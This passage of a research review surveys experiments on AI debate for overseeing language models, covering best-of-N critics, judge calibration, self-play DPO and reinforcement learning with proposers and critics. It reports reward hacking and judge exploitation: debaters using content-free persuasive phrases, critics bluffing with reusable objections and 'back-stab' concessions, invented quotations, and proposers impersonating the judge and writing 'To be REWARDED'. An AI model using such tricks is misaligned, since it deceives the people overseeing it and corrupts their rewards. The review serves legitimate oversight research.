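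The gains might also come from extra computation, since a debate contains more text than a lone answer. To test this, the researchers let the proposer think for as long as the longest critique and rebuttal together. Answers improved on all three benchmarks. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but extra thinking did better on Lean. Extra thinking also did not make the judge harder to exploit, because selecting against the judge alone still reduced accuracy on two of the benchmarks.

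The general pattern also appeared with several other debaters and judges, and in a second sample of 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. But the samples are small and come from three domains with checkable answers, and the researchers did not test how much the results depend on the debaters' prompts.

### Why a stronger critic added little

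Replacing the static critic with a best-of-10 critic made almost no difference to proposer accuracy on any of the three benchmarks. Selecting rebuttals also made almost no difference. On LiveCodeBench without rebuttals, the effect of a stronger critic was noisy or negative. With rebuttals, it looked slightly positive when selection on the proposer was strong, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show whether the effect was real.

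This is weak evidence that an adversarial critic is unnecessary, because the method is bad at detecting small benefits. Gentle selection barely changes how the answers rank. Strong selection can change the ranking more, but its estimates depend on fewer texts. At M = 10, the five most damaging of the 50 critiques carry 65% of the weight. Proposer accuracy was also close to its ceiling on two of the benchmarks, which left little for a better critic to improve. Arcadia Alignment calls the result inconclusive and suggests that a stronger critic may help only once the proposer has learned to exploit a static one.

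Each answer's static-critic score in these experiments is an average over 50 critiques, which is easy to miss when reading the comparison. A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post distinguishes averaging extra critiques, which gives a steadier score, from searching them for the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, while searching had very little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. The commenter also reports that this debate-like averaging beat simple majority voting by about 20 points, which surprised them because other recent work had found voting hard to beat.

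The benefit of averaging may not carry over to training, where much of the noise averages out over many updates anyway.

A stronger critic should matter most when decisive critiques are rare. Suppose a right answer always scores 0.8, and a wrong one scores 0.9 unless a critique finds its error, in which case it scores 0.1. Averaging then picks the right answer if more than one critique in eight finds the error. A best-of-10 critic needs only about one in 75. Selecting critiques therefore changes the outcome only for errors between those two rates. Easier errors don't need it, and harder ones defeat it. (The example assumes that no critique can hurt the right answer.)

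### What made a critique strong

A stronger critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions. Arcadia Alignment attributes this to numerical counterexamples, which are inputs on which a program gives the wrong output. Finding one was near the limit of the critic's ability, so some critiques found one and others didn't.

In one problem, a walker starts at the centre of a star with *N* arms, each *M* points long, and moves at random, painting every point it reaches. The program must compute the average number of steps until all the points are painted. The proposer guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) because it gave the right answer, 20, for the sample with *N* = 2 and *M* = 2.

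In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases, concluded that the formula matched them, and then asserted that such a simple formula could not be right in general. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a strong critique, the critic tried *N* = 2 and *M* = 1, for which the formula gives 6, and stated that the true value was 4. The judge's probability that the program was correct fell to zero.

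The true value is 5: one step to the first point, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other point. The strong critique was right that the formula is wrong, but it also miscalculated the value. The weak critique tested the same case and found no conflict with the formula only because it made a different arithmetic mistake and got 6.

The judge reached the right verdict, but it seems to have responded to the appearance of a counterexample, and it had no chance to redo the sum before answering. The same kind of mistake could lead it to reject a correct program. Selecting the most damaging critiques is safe only if convincing counterexamples are easier to produce against wrong programs than against correct ones. That is plausible, since real counterexamples exist for wrong programs, but a single transcript can't show how often it holds.

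On another question, selecting critiques made the proposer less accurate. Even in the strongest critique of a wrong program, the critic tried two inputs, admitted that the program handled both, and claimed that some other input would break it. If no critique can locate the error, selection can only distinguish the objections by their wording and confidence.

To save money, the researchers had also turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning. The critic therefore had to search for errors in front of the judge, and it often made several false accusations before finding a real flaw, which gave the judge reason to distrust it. Selection may have partly rewarded critiques just for avoiding these false starts. A critic that could reason privately might avoid them routinely, which would reduce the difference between weak and strong critiques.

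Judges in real training would probably reason before answering too. In its main experiments, Arcadia Alignment had the judge answer without reasoning to prevent ties between answers. As a check on LiveCodeBench, it let the judge reason and averaged eight verdicts. The only considerable change was that selection against the judge alone became more accurate. The judge's reasoning added little when a critic was present.

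### When a critic improves the judge's verdicts

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, also uses a proposer and a critic but focuses on the judge. It involved no selection or training, so it measures how well a judge labels answers, not whether the answers improve. Its critic could agree with the proposer if it found the answer correct, whereas Arcadia Alignment's critic was instructed not to concede.

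The study compared debate with two other conditions. In one, the judge saw only the answer. In the other, called open consultancy, the proposer also defended its answer, but nobody criticised it. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The researchers later added mathematics, and *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports results for eight combinations of task and models.

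Their main measure is macro-F1. An F1 score for correct answers combines the share of them that the judge accepts with the share of accepted answers that are correct. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for wrong answers. A judge that accepts every answer therefore gets a low macro-F1. If 61% of answers are correct, such a judge is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer alone | Open consultancy | Debate |
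|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
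| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate scored higher than open consultancy in seven of the eight rows, but Elasky and colleagues count only five of these as improvements, leaving out gpt-oss in programming and the smallest judge in mathematics. Much of debate's lead in mathematics comes from consultancy's low scores. The gpt-oss judge did just as well there with the answer alone as with debate, and the smallest judge did better with the answer alone. The answer-alone column is the more relevant comparison for training because it corresponds to proposer-only training. Debate clearly improved on it in one programming row and both puzzle rows, and by a smaller margin in one mathematics row.

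In those three clear cases, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often under debate than under consultancy, and rejected correct answers about as often. Accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the proposer to repeat it.

One reader objected that macro-F1 could favour debate unfairly, because judges accept more answers under consultancy, and a judge guessing at random gets a higher macro-F1 by accepting half of the answers than by accepting nearly all of them. Elasky and colleagues replied with accuracy figures. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on this measure but still significant in the same five rows, including 7.6 points in programming and about 11 on the puzzles. They also calculated that the difference in how often judges accepted answers could explain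 only about one point of the 14-point macro-F1 gain in programming.

### The critic has to know more than the judge

Among the original five pairings, debate helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate had no effect, the critic was slightly worse than the judge (gpt-oss) or only 0.7 points better (Qwen3.5-35B). In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

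Changing the judge is a more direct test. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B raised macro-F1 from 0.661 to 0.801 from the answer alone, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 with debate, and debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14 points to about three. Arcadia Alignment's check also found that a better judge helps most where there is no critic.

Adding more one-sided argument did not help the judges the way adding a critic did. A second consultant, with its own answer, made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

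*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* adds a second requirement, that the judge check the critic's claims for itself. In a review of transcripts with correct verdicts, the judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in 91% to 100% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where it tended to summarise what the critic said.

The evidence for this second requirement is weaker. Both requirements failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell from the data whether each one matters separately. The later post describes the judges' behaviour as "likely just rubber stamping". In programming, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it correctly identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics are wrong more often on hard questions, so some of this drop would occur even if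 the judge were independent. But judges that benefited from debate also ended up within three points of the critic's macro-F1, as they would if they mostly adopted its opinion.

If so, the benefit depends on the critic having an incentive to be right. A critic rewarded for every rejection has no such incentive, and if the judge deferred to it, its spurious objections would lower the proposer's reward. The same reader raised a version of this concern, saying that a critic free to agree makes the protocol sound like "a scaffolded grader" instead of adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates are not adversarial. They hope to train models both in a zero-sum game and in a second game that still rewards the winner of a disagreement. In the second game, neither debater earns anything for agreeing, and both lose reward if they agree on a wrong answer.

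The critic's freedom to agree may also explain why rebuttals did not help. In the pairings that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. A critic that can accept correct answers makes few false accusations for the proposer to rebut. Arcadia Alignment's critic had to attack every answer, even correct ones, and in that setup a rebuttal improved accuracy on two of three benchmarks.

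## Self-play training with debaters assigned to opposite answers

Two experiments went beyond selection and trained debaters to defend assigned answers about hidden QuALITY stories. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, the debaters became more persuasive, but judges were not clearly more accurate with the stronger debaters. In New York University's 2024 experiment, judge accuracy rose by four percentage points.

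### Single-turn debates at Anthropic

Ansh Radhakrishnan, who ran Anthropic's experiment, gave each side a single speech. Anthropic's earlier debaters had failed to engage with their opponents and were not coherent enough to debate for several rounds. Neither debater saw the other's speech, so each could only guess what the other would argue.

A fine-tuned Claude 2 wrote both speeches, and another version of the same model judged them. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each speech was the judge's logit for its answer minus the logit for the opposing answer. If the logits were 2.0 for answer A and 0.5 for answer B, the speech for A received 1.5 and the speech for B received −1.5. At first the reward also included a score from a preference model, but Radhakrishnan got similar results without it.

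In early runs the judge stayed fixed, and the debater learned a phrase that the judge favored even though it contained no information about the story. When the debater had to defend a wrong answer, it would concede that the right answer might appear correct "at first glance", then claim that a closer look supported its own answer.

Radhakrishnan then trained the judge in parallel with the debater, using the correct answers to the 1,586 training questions, and the problem disappeared. A plausible explanation is that a judge trained on the correct answers can learn that a phrase used mainly to defend wrong answers is evidence that the answer is wrong. Sample speeches from the strongest debater still contain milder concessions, but they appear on both the correct and the wrong side.

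This remedy requires knowing the correct answers, which developers won't know for the questions debate is meant to address. Radhakrishnan proposed training the judge and debater on tasks with known answers, then freezing the judge while the debater trains on a new task, but had not yet tried it.

Accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose as the judge trained. A "blind" judge, which trained on the same questions but never read the speeches, did not improve.

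| Training step | Judge that reads the debate | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge had therefore become better at reading debates. But each figure averages over debaters of every strength, so the table provides little evidence about whether the arguments became more useful.

Radhakrishnan compared judge accuracy with the debaters' Elo ratings. The ratings rose with training and rose further with best-of-N selection, but accuracy showed no strong trend. He thought the models' limited abilities were a more likely cause than a flaw in debate itself, but the experiment could not test that. One would also expect accuracy to stay flat if training made both debaters more persuasive by the same amount. Judge accuracy fell sharply when the two debaters differed in strength, though less with the judge from step 50.

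Radhakrishnan read roughly 30 debates without knowing which model had written them, and his impression was that training taught the debater to find better evidence. The amount it quoted stayed about the same.

The published transcripts show that a quotation check can guarantee little. In one, the debater defends the correct answer, that a young man called Johnny finds old Mrs Perkins amusing. It quotes the same line, in which Johnny laughs, as evidence from two different scenes, and the software verifies it both times. In another, a debater defends the wrong answer, that Dan took Blote to a time machine factory, with genuine quotations in which Blote believes he has arrived at one. The right answer is a prison, but the best quotation for it fails the strict matching test and reaches the judge marked as unverified.

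### Turning verdicts into pairs of speeches

Arnesen and colleagues used a much smaller debater, Llama-3-8B, in two-turn debates. They first trained it to imitate 2,574 speeches, 564 by human debaters and the rest by GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 selection. Most of the speeches it imitated had therefore already been selected for persuasiveness.

Self-play came next. The researchers compared alternative speeches for the same side as follows:

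1. They choose one side as the target. It writes two opening speeches, while the other side writes one. This makes two versions of the first turn.
2. In each version, the target writes two second speeches and the other side again writes one, which makes four complete debates.
3. The judge reads all four and gives its confidence in the target's answer.
4. A second speech earns the confidence from its own debate. An opening speech earns the average from the two debates that grew out of it.

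Suppose the two second speeches that follow the first opening lead to confidences of 80% and 60%, and the two that follow the second opening both lead to 50%. The openings then score 0.70 and 0.50, the averages of those confidences. Each second speech is compared only with the other one that followed the same opening, so the procedure produces three pairs, one of openings and two of second speeches. Doing this for both sides of 1,252 questions gave 7,512 pairs, and the researchers ran two such rounds.

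Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs like these without a separate reward model. Let π_θ be the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. For a speech *y* written in response to a prompt *x*, let

*h*(*y*) = log[π_θ(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)],

which is positive if training has made the speech more likely. If *y*_w is the better speech and *y*_l the worse, standard DPO maximises the average of

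log σ(β[*h*(*y*_w) − *h*(*y*_l)]),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The constant β controls how firmly training holds the model to its starting point.

Standard DPO records only which speech won. A speech that earned 0.71 against 0.70 counts as much as one that earned 0.90 against 0.20, although the first difference may be noise. Arnesen and colleagues kept the size of the reward *r* by giving each pair a target probability:

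P = σ(γ*r*(*y*₀) − γ*r*(*y*₁)).

The model's own preference is P_θ = σ(β[*h*(*y*₀) − *h*(*y*₁)]), and training minimises the cross-entropy between the two,

−P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ),

plus a small supervised term that makes the better speech more likely. For debate they set γ to 7. A difference of 0.20 in reward then gives a target of 80%, and a difference of 0.01 gives 52%.

Without the supervised term, the loss for a pair is lowest when *h*(*y*₀) − *h*(*y*₁) equals (γ/β)(*r*(*y*₀) − *r*(*y*₁)). With β at 0.5, γ/β is 14. A speech whose reward is 0.20 higher than its rival's should therefore become about 16 times more likely relative to that rival, while one whose reward is 0.01 higher should gain only 15%. This is the same exponential weighting as in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with λ equal to 1/14. If the labels record only which speech won, the loss on each pair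 keeps falling as the gap in *h* between the winner and the loser grows, however large it gets.

Using the size of the reward in training made the debater more persuasive. After one round of training, the version rewarded with the logit of the judge's confidence beat standard DPO in 71% of debates, and the version rewarded with the logarithm beat it in 67%. Both lost narrowly to the version rewarded with the confidence itself, which the researchers adopted.

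### Why the judge needed training too

The reward was now the judge's stated confidence, so the judge needed to be calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% chance should turn out right about 70% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo was badly overconfident as a judge.

The judge also accepted answers too readily. With no training on either side, it accepted a lone consultant's answer 72% of the time, although half the assigned answers were wrong. Even if a judge with that acceptance rate accepted every correct answer, it would also accept 44% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy could be at most 78%. At 90% acceptance, the maximum is 60%. Arnesen and colleagues note that the judge in Khan and colleagues' best-of-N experiments agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. That particular judge may explain much of the fall in accuracy under consultancy in those experiments.

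The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts, along with the human judges' verdicts and confidence levels. Roughly one verdict in ten may have been wrong, but the method does not require knowing the correct answers. The best-calibrated confidence came from the probability the model assigned to each debater's name, rather than the percentage it wrote down.

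In preliminary experiments, the same team had found two simple tricks that worked on the untrained judge. A debater could begin and end its speech by restating the question and its own answer, or it could finish by imitating the format of a verdict in its favour. Each trick raised the judge's error rate by ten percentage points when the debater arguing for the wrong answer used it. After the judge was fine-tuned on human verdicts, neither trick had any effect. However, the researchers had thought of these tricks themselves, and the judge stayed fixed while the debaters trained against it.

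### Better debaters, better verdicts

The debater's win rate against versions of itself from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%, and the final version beat the initial one in 82.5% of debates. Although the debater's reward did not depend on which answer was correct, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the final debater than with the initial one (p < 10^-6).

A gain of four percentage points on 433 test questions is about 17 more correct verdicts, too few to produce such a small p-value if each question counted once. The test presumably included repeated debates or intermediate stages of training. The result is still the first evidence that training a debater to win can make its judge more accurate. Accuracy rose on both easy and hard questions.

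Consultancy training also made the consultant more persuasive. The judge accepted the initial consultant's answer 36% of the time and the final consultant's answer about half the time, but the judge's accuracy showed no trend.

### Seeing both sides without a debate

Arnesen and colleagues tested how much of debate's benefit comes from rebuttal by showing the judge the same consultants' speeches in three ways.

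*Single consultancy* is the ordinary kind, with one consultant arguing for one answer. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge reads a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the probabilities it gives. Suppose the judge gives the right answer a probability of 70% after reading the consultant who argues for it, and 40% after reading the other consultant. In single consultancy, the judge would be right in the first case and wrong in the second. The average is 55%, so the ensemble picks the right answer. Averaging cancels out the judge's general tendency to agree with whichever consultant it reads.

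In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together and can compare their evidence. All three cases use the same training, which rewards success in single consultancy.

The table gives judge accuracy over all stages of training. "Easier" questions are the 66% that the debater answered correctly before DPO when it was free to choose its answer.

| Protocol | All questions | Easier | Harder |
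|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Double consultancy closes seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate, so most of debate's advantage came from showing the judge both cases side by side. Single-turn debates, in which the debaters could not reply to each other, led to verdicts just as accurate as two-turn debates. Either the debaters did not refute each other usefully or the judge ignored the refutations.

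Most of the remaining two-point gap comes from the harder questions, where debate leads double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easier ones. The harder questions are those on which the debater itself favoured the wrong answer, so they are where an overseer would most want help.

Having an opponent during training may matter even if the opponent's replies do not. In single-turn debates, the judge reads one independent speech for each answer, as in double consultancy, so only the speakers' training differs. A consultant is rewarded for a speech that sounds good alone, whereas a debater's speech has to hold up next to the case for the other answer. The judge was equally accurate in both settings at the start of training. From halfway through, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for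 all but the final consultant.

This is the study's best evidence that competition itself improves arguments, but it is still tentative. In the team's preliminary single-turn experiments, which used different models and combined DPO with best-of-N selection, double consultancy did as well as debate and improved at the same rate.

### How the speeches changed

By the end of training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The final consultant quoted 70% less than the initial one, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the material quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

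Arnesen and colleagues then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, a judge that none of the models had trained against. Win rates under GPT-4o and the judge used in training had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants. Much of what the consultants had learned apparently worked only on the judge used in training. Both judges are OpenAI models, so a weakness they share would not lower either correlation.

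The researchers did not report how speech length changed. Speeches could hardly have grown much longer, because most of the samples break off mid-sentence, apparently at a length limit.

The samples cover two randomly chosen debate questions, each argued by three versions of the model. Llama without any debate training greets the "esteemed judge" and quotes nothing. After supervised training, it quotes the story but repeats the same few sentences until the speech ends. After DPO, its quotations are longer and more frequent, but it still repeats itself in one of the two debates.

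Some of the added quotation is padding. One question asks whether a man wanted to marry his girlfriend forever or live with her for a while. The debater arguing for marriage ends both speeches by quoting a long passage in which the man kicks a broken lift and looks up a telephone number to complain. Because the judge is told to trust verified quotations, a long quotation may win some credit whatever it contains. Counting quoted words does not distinguish padding from relevant evidence.

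The same debate contains a clearly spurious critique. In its opening speech, before reading anything from its opponent, the other debater says twice that the opponent's quotation "is not found in the text". In its second speech, it makes the same charge against a real quotation and offers a supposed correction that is identical to it. Software had marked the disputed quotation as genuine, so the judge could have known the charge was false.

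In the other debate, each debater accuses the other more than once of "an incomplete reading of the story". One also complains that its opponent offers no evidence, even though the opponent has quoted the story several times.

Some of this behaviour was present before DPO. Debaters had instructions to criticise their opponent even in the opening speech, when there was nothing yet to criticise, and the supervised model already made vague accusations of this kind. The false claim about a missing quotation appears only after DPO. Two debates are too few to show how common it became, or whether a debater ever won because of it.

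The consultant samples match the measurements more closely. The trained consultant repeats its first speech almost word for word. In one case it also puts its quotations in ordinary quotation marks, without the tags that let the software verify them. If this happened often, part of the measured fall in quotation may be a change of format. In the other case, with no opponent to point out the error, it attributes the line "You've had your eye on her for some time" to two different characters. A fuller quotation in an earlier version of the speech shows that a third character said it, as an accusation against one of those two.

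### What an 8-billion-parameter debater leaves untested

The judge in this experiment was a more capable model than the debaters, whose only advantage was that they could read the story. Debaters that reason better than their judge might learn quite different tricks. Arnesen and colleagues mention obfuscated arguments as one possibility, which the 8-billion-parameter debaters were unlikely to discover.

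The optimisation was also fairly light, with two rounds of DPO that each restarted from the supervised model. All the questions came from QuALITY, where a judge can rely on verified quotations, and the best-of-N results had already been much weaker on tasks without a hidden text. The researchers did not test whether the final debater, if allowed to choose its answer, would pick the right one more often than the 66% it managed before DPO. Kenton and colleagues later trained models that choose their own answers.

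### Evolving the instructions instead of the weights

In a later experiment, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) kept the assigned sides and hidden stories but evolved the prompts that tell a debater how to argue, without changing the model's weights. They began with 35 prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, they tested the prompts against each other in debates, removed the weaker half of each family, and had a language model write variations on the rest.

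The researchers compared selecting prompts for persuasiveness with selecting them for helping the judge reach the correct answer, using models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Prompts selected for persuasiveness led to equal or higher accuracy on new questions, and their accuracy fell less between the training questions and the new ones.

Reedi and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.892 between a prompt's Elo rating and judge accuracy on test questions. That figure comes from the smallest model and only ten questions, and it covers all the families, including one of deliberately inept strategies in which the researchers kept the losers instead of the winners. Very weak prompts will lower both a debater's rating and the judge's accuracy, so the correlation could be high even if rating and accuracy were only weakly related among the competent strategies.

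The ratings of the separate families reveal more about style. In the plotted run, which used the smallest model and 100 questions, rational argument improved fastest and led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. Two generations of one run are weak evidence, and the design guaranteed that deceptive prompts would survive to the end, since prompts competed for places only within their own family. But if the run had stopped at generation 15, the researchers would have concluded that selection for winning favours rational argument.

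## Reinforcement learning with a proposer and a critic

Two studies from 2026 trained a proposer that chooses its own answers and faces a critic, unlike the debaters trained in 2023 and 2024. In both, the proposer's answers improved and the critic learned to bluff. In one study the judge came to reject many correct answers, while in the other its verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start.

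### One training step

In each training step, one model writes a solution as the proposer and then an attack on it as the critic, reasoning privately before each. A fixed judge then gives a verdict, which determines the opposing rewards for the two roles. The training algorithm compares each output's reward with the average for its role and adjusts the model's shared weights to make above-average outputs more likely and the rest less likely.

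The smaller of the two studies, by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), made this comparison in a simple way. They ran eight debates on each question and subtracted the average reward of the eight proposers from each proposer's reward:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − mean(*r*).

The update changes the log-probability of each output in proportion to *A*ᵢ. If the judge accepts two of the eight answers, each accepted answer gets +0.75 and each rejected one −0.25. The same calculation applies separately to the critiques. Six of them win, so each winning critique gets +0.25 and each losing one −0.75.

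This method compares critiques of eight different solutions, so a poor critique can earn a positive score just because the solution it attacked was poor. Kenton and colleagues avoided this in their 2026 study at Google DeepMind. For each question, their system picks one turn at random, generates everything before it once, and then samples several versions of that turn alone. When it picks the critique, all the critics attack the same solution, so differences in reward come from the critiques and from noise in the verdicts. When it picks the solution, each version faces one new critique, so its reward still depends partly on luck.

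### A critic that agreed first and attacked last

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder questions in MATH, a set of competition math problems. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They compared four kinds of training: proposer-only training (called consultancy), training on the true answers, a two-turn debate that ended with the critique, and a four-turn debate. In the four-turn debate, the proposer answered the critique and the critic then made a closing statement.

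Proposer accuracy on held-out questions rose in all four runs. Training with true answers worked best, proposer-only training worked worst, and both forms of debate came in between, as the researchers had predicted. When they repeated the runs with the debaters' own model as the judge, the four methods no longer differed clearly. That judge could already classify answers almost perfectly at the start.

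After about 50 steps of the four-turn run, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The stronger judge followed the same trend more slowly.

The transcripts showed two habits. In the first, the critic attacked every solution in harsh, emotive language, typically complaining that it "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". That objection fits almost any short solution to a competition problem, so the critic could reuse it without finding an error. This habit is an example of the universal judge-hacking that Arcadia Alignment warned its best-of-N method would miss.

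The second habit appeared only in the four-turn debates. The critic first agreed that the proposal seemed correct, then declared it incorrect in its closing statement, a tactic Wells and colleagues call a back-stab. The early agreement probably helped the critic because it gave the proposer nothing to rebut, and the proposer had no turn left after the accusation.

They blame two features of the game. The critic earns reward only by getting the answer rejected, with no incentive to be honest, and it also speaks last. They suggest two remedies, neither of which they had tested:

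- **A penalty for spurious critiques.** The critic would lose heavily if the proposer could show that its objection was spurious. Someone still has to decide when the proposer has shown this. If the same weak judge decides, the proposer gains a reason to call every objection spurious.
- **Simultaneous closing statements.** This would take away the critic's last word, but a critic could still bluff.

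Wells and colleagues don't know whether such patches would produce a robust protocol or just expose subtler failures one after another.

The proposer kept improving even though the judge was likely to reject a correct answer, because a correct answer still had a better chance of being accepted than a wrong one. The researchers therefore argue that a dishonest critic is tolerable if only the proposals matter. But the evidence that debate beat proposer-only training is weak. Each curve comes from a single random seed, the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the proposer-only prompt, and they had no run with a static critic. They describe the results as signs of life.

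### Debate at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues trained a more capable model on harder questions. The model in training, or policy, was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that had received only supervised training, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

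The main comparison was between proposer-only training and a two-turn debate in which the critic spoke last. A third run used the true answers as the reward, to show roughly how much the policy could learn.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Proposer only | 72.6% |
| Proposer and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers as reward | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge's verdicts as the reward and using the true answers. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. In proposer-only training, accuracy soon fell while the reward kept rising, whereas in debate accuracy stayed near its maximum. On fuzzier tasks, where nobody can measure accuracy, a developer would not know when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is worth more than the two-point difference suggests.

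They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let TP be the number of correct answers that the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the correct answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

This coefficient falls when a proposer fools the judge, which raises false positives, or when a critic does, which raises false negatives. The coefficient fell steadily in proposer-only training and stayed stable for much longer in debate.

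To see whether the debaters were still learning, the researchers also matched each role against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The proposer improved over roughly the first 40% of training and the critic over the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and they did not seem to cycle through strategies that beat each other in turn.

### What the proposer learned when nobody answered back

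Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge, or of a critic who had found nothing wrong. These comments appeared in about 90% of outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and often just repeated the proposer's steps.

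One sample solution is for a problem in which a boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order to the top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer's solution assumed that letter 9 always arrives before the secretary types anything else. Any subset of the first seven letters could still be in the pile, so its answer was 2⁷ = 128.

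But letter 9 might already have been typed, or it might arrive after some of the other letters have been typed. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704.

After reaching 128, the proposer described an imaginary Bob checking its steps and finding no flaw. It then had an imaginary judge call the argument simple and correct, and ended by repeating "To be REWARDED." The real judge accepted the answer, even though its own summary placed letter 9 last in the afternoon's order and the proposer's solution placed that letter first.

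The prompt probably influenced the form of this trick. Even in proposer-only training, the prompt described an opponent called Bob who would examine the proposer's solution, and a judge whom the proposer had to convince to be rewarded. Without these characters in the prompt, the proposer might have learned a different trick.

In debate, the proposer did not make a habit of impersonating a critic. Kenton and colleagues do not have a full explanation, but an invented critic who finds no errors is presumably less convincing when a real critic then alleges one. The proposer still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

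### What the critic learned

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, even though the usual prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. A second prompt told the critic to give the strongest evidence against the solution, and critics trained with either prompt ended up behaving the same way. Wells and colleagues had expected something like this. They suspect a prompt mostly sets where training begins, and its influence may fade as training continues.

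Against the standard judge, the critic settled on two kinds of objection. Some identified steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, and these convinced the judge. Others quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether its numbers had to be real. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the eight verdicts, but the critic could still gain from them, because winning one verdict in eight earns 0.125, while conceding to a judge that accepts the answer earns nothing.

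In one sample debate, the critic correctly identifies an error in the proposer's solution, as the designers hoped. The task is to find the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer finds a lower bound for one quantity and assumes that the quantity can reach it, which gives an answer of about 15.86. The critic replies, in roughly 80 words, that at this bound a cubic equation has only one real root, but a valid solution requires three. The true minimum is about 15.97. The judge checks the critic's claim at length before rejecting the answer.

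In another example, the solution is correct, but the critic claims it handles a special case inconsistently. The judge checks the case, finds that the proposer handled it properly, and accepts the answer.

Even an accurate criticism can mislead under these rules, because the verdict is supposed to depend only on the final answer. A solution with a gap in its reasoning may still end with the right number. Once the critic points out the gap, the judge can't rely on the proposer's answer and may have to solve the problem itself. As Kenton and colleagues point out, that is much harder than checking a single disputed step, which was the task debate was supposed to leave for the judge.

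### A weaker judge and an extra turn

The standard judge reasoned step by step before giving its verdict and often redid the mathematics. To test a judge that could not do this, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible answer to fewer than 50 words.

| Protocol with the weakened judge | Proposer's style | Critic's style |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | Impersonates the judge, adds comments such as "The judge is convinced" | None |
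| Critic | Much as with the standard judge | Invents quotations, claims the proposer misread the question, uses bold text and capitals |
| Critic and rebuttal | Uses bold text, capitals and accusations in its rebuttal | Much as in the row above |

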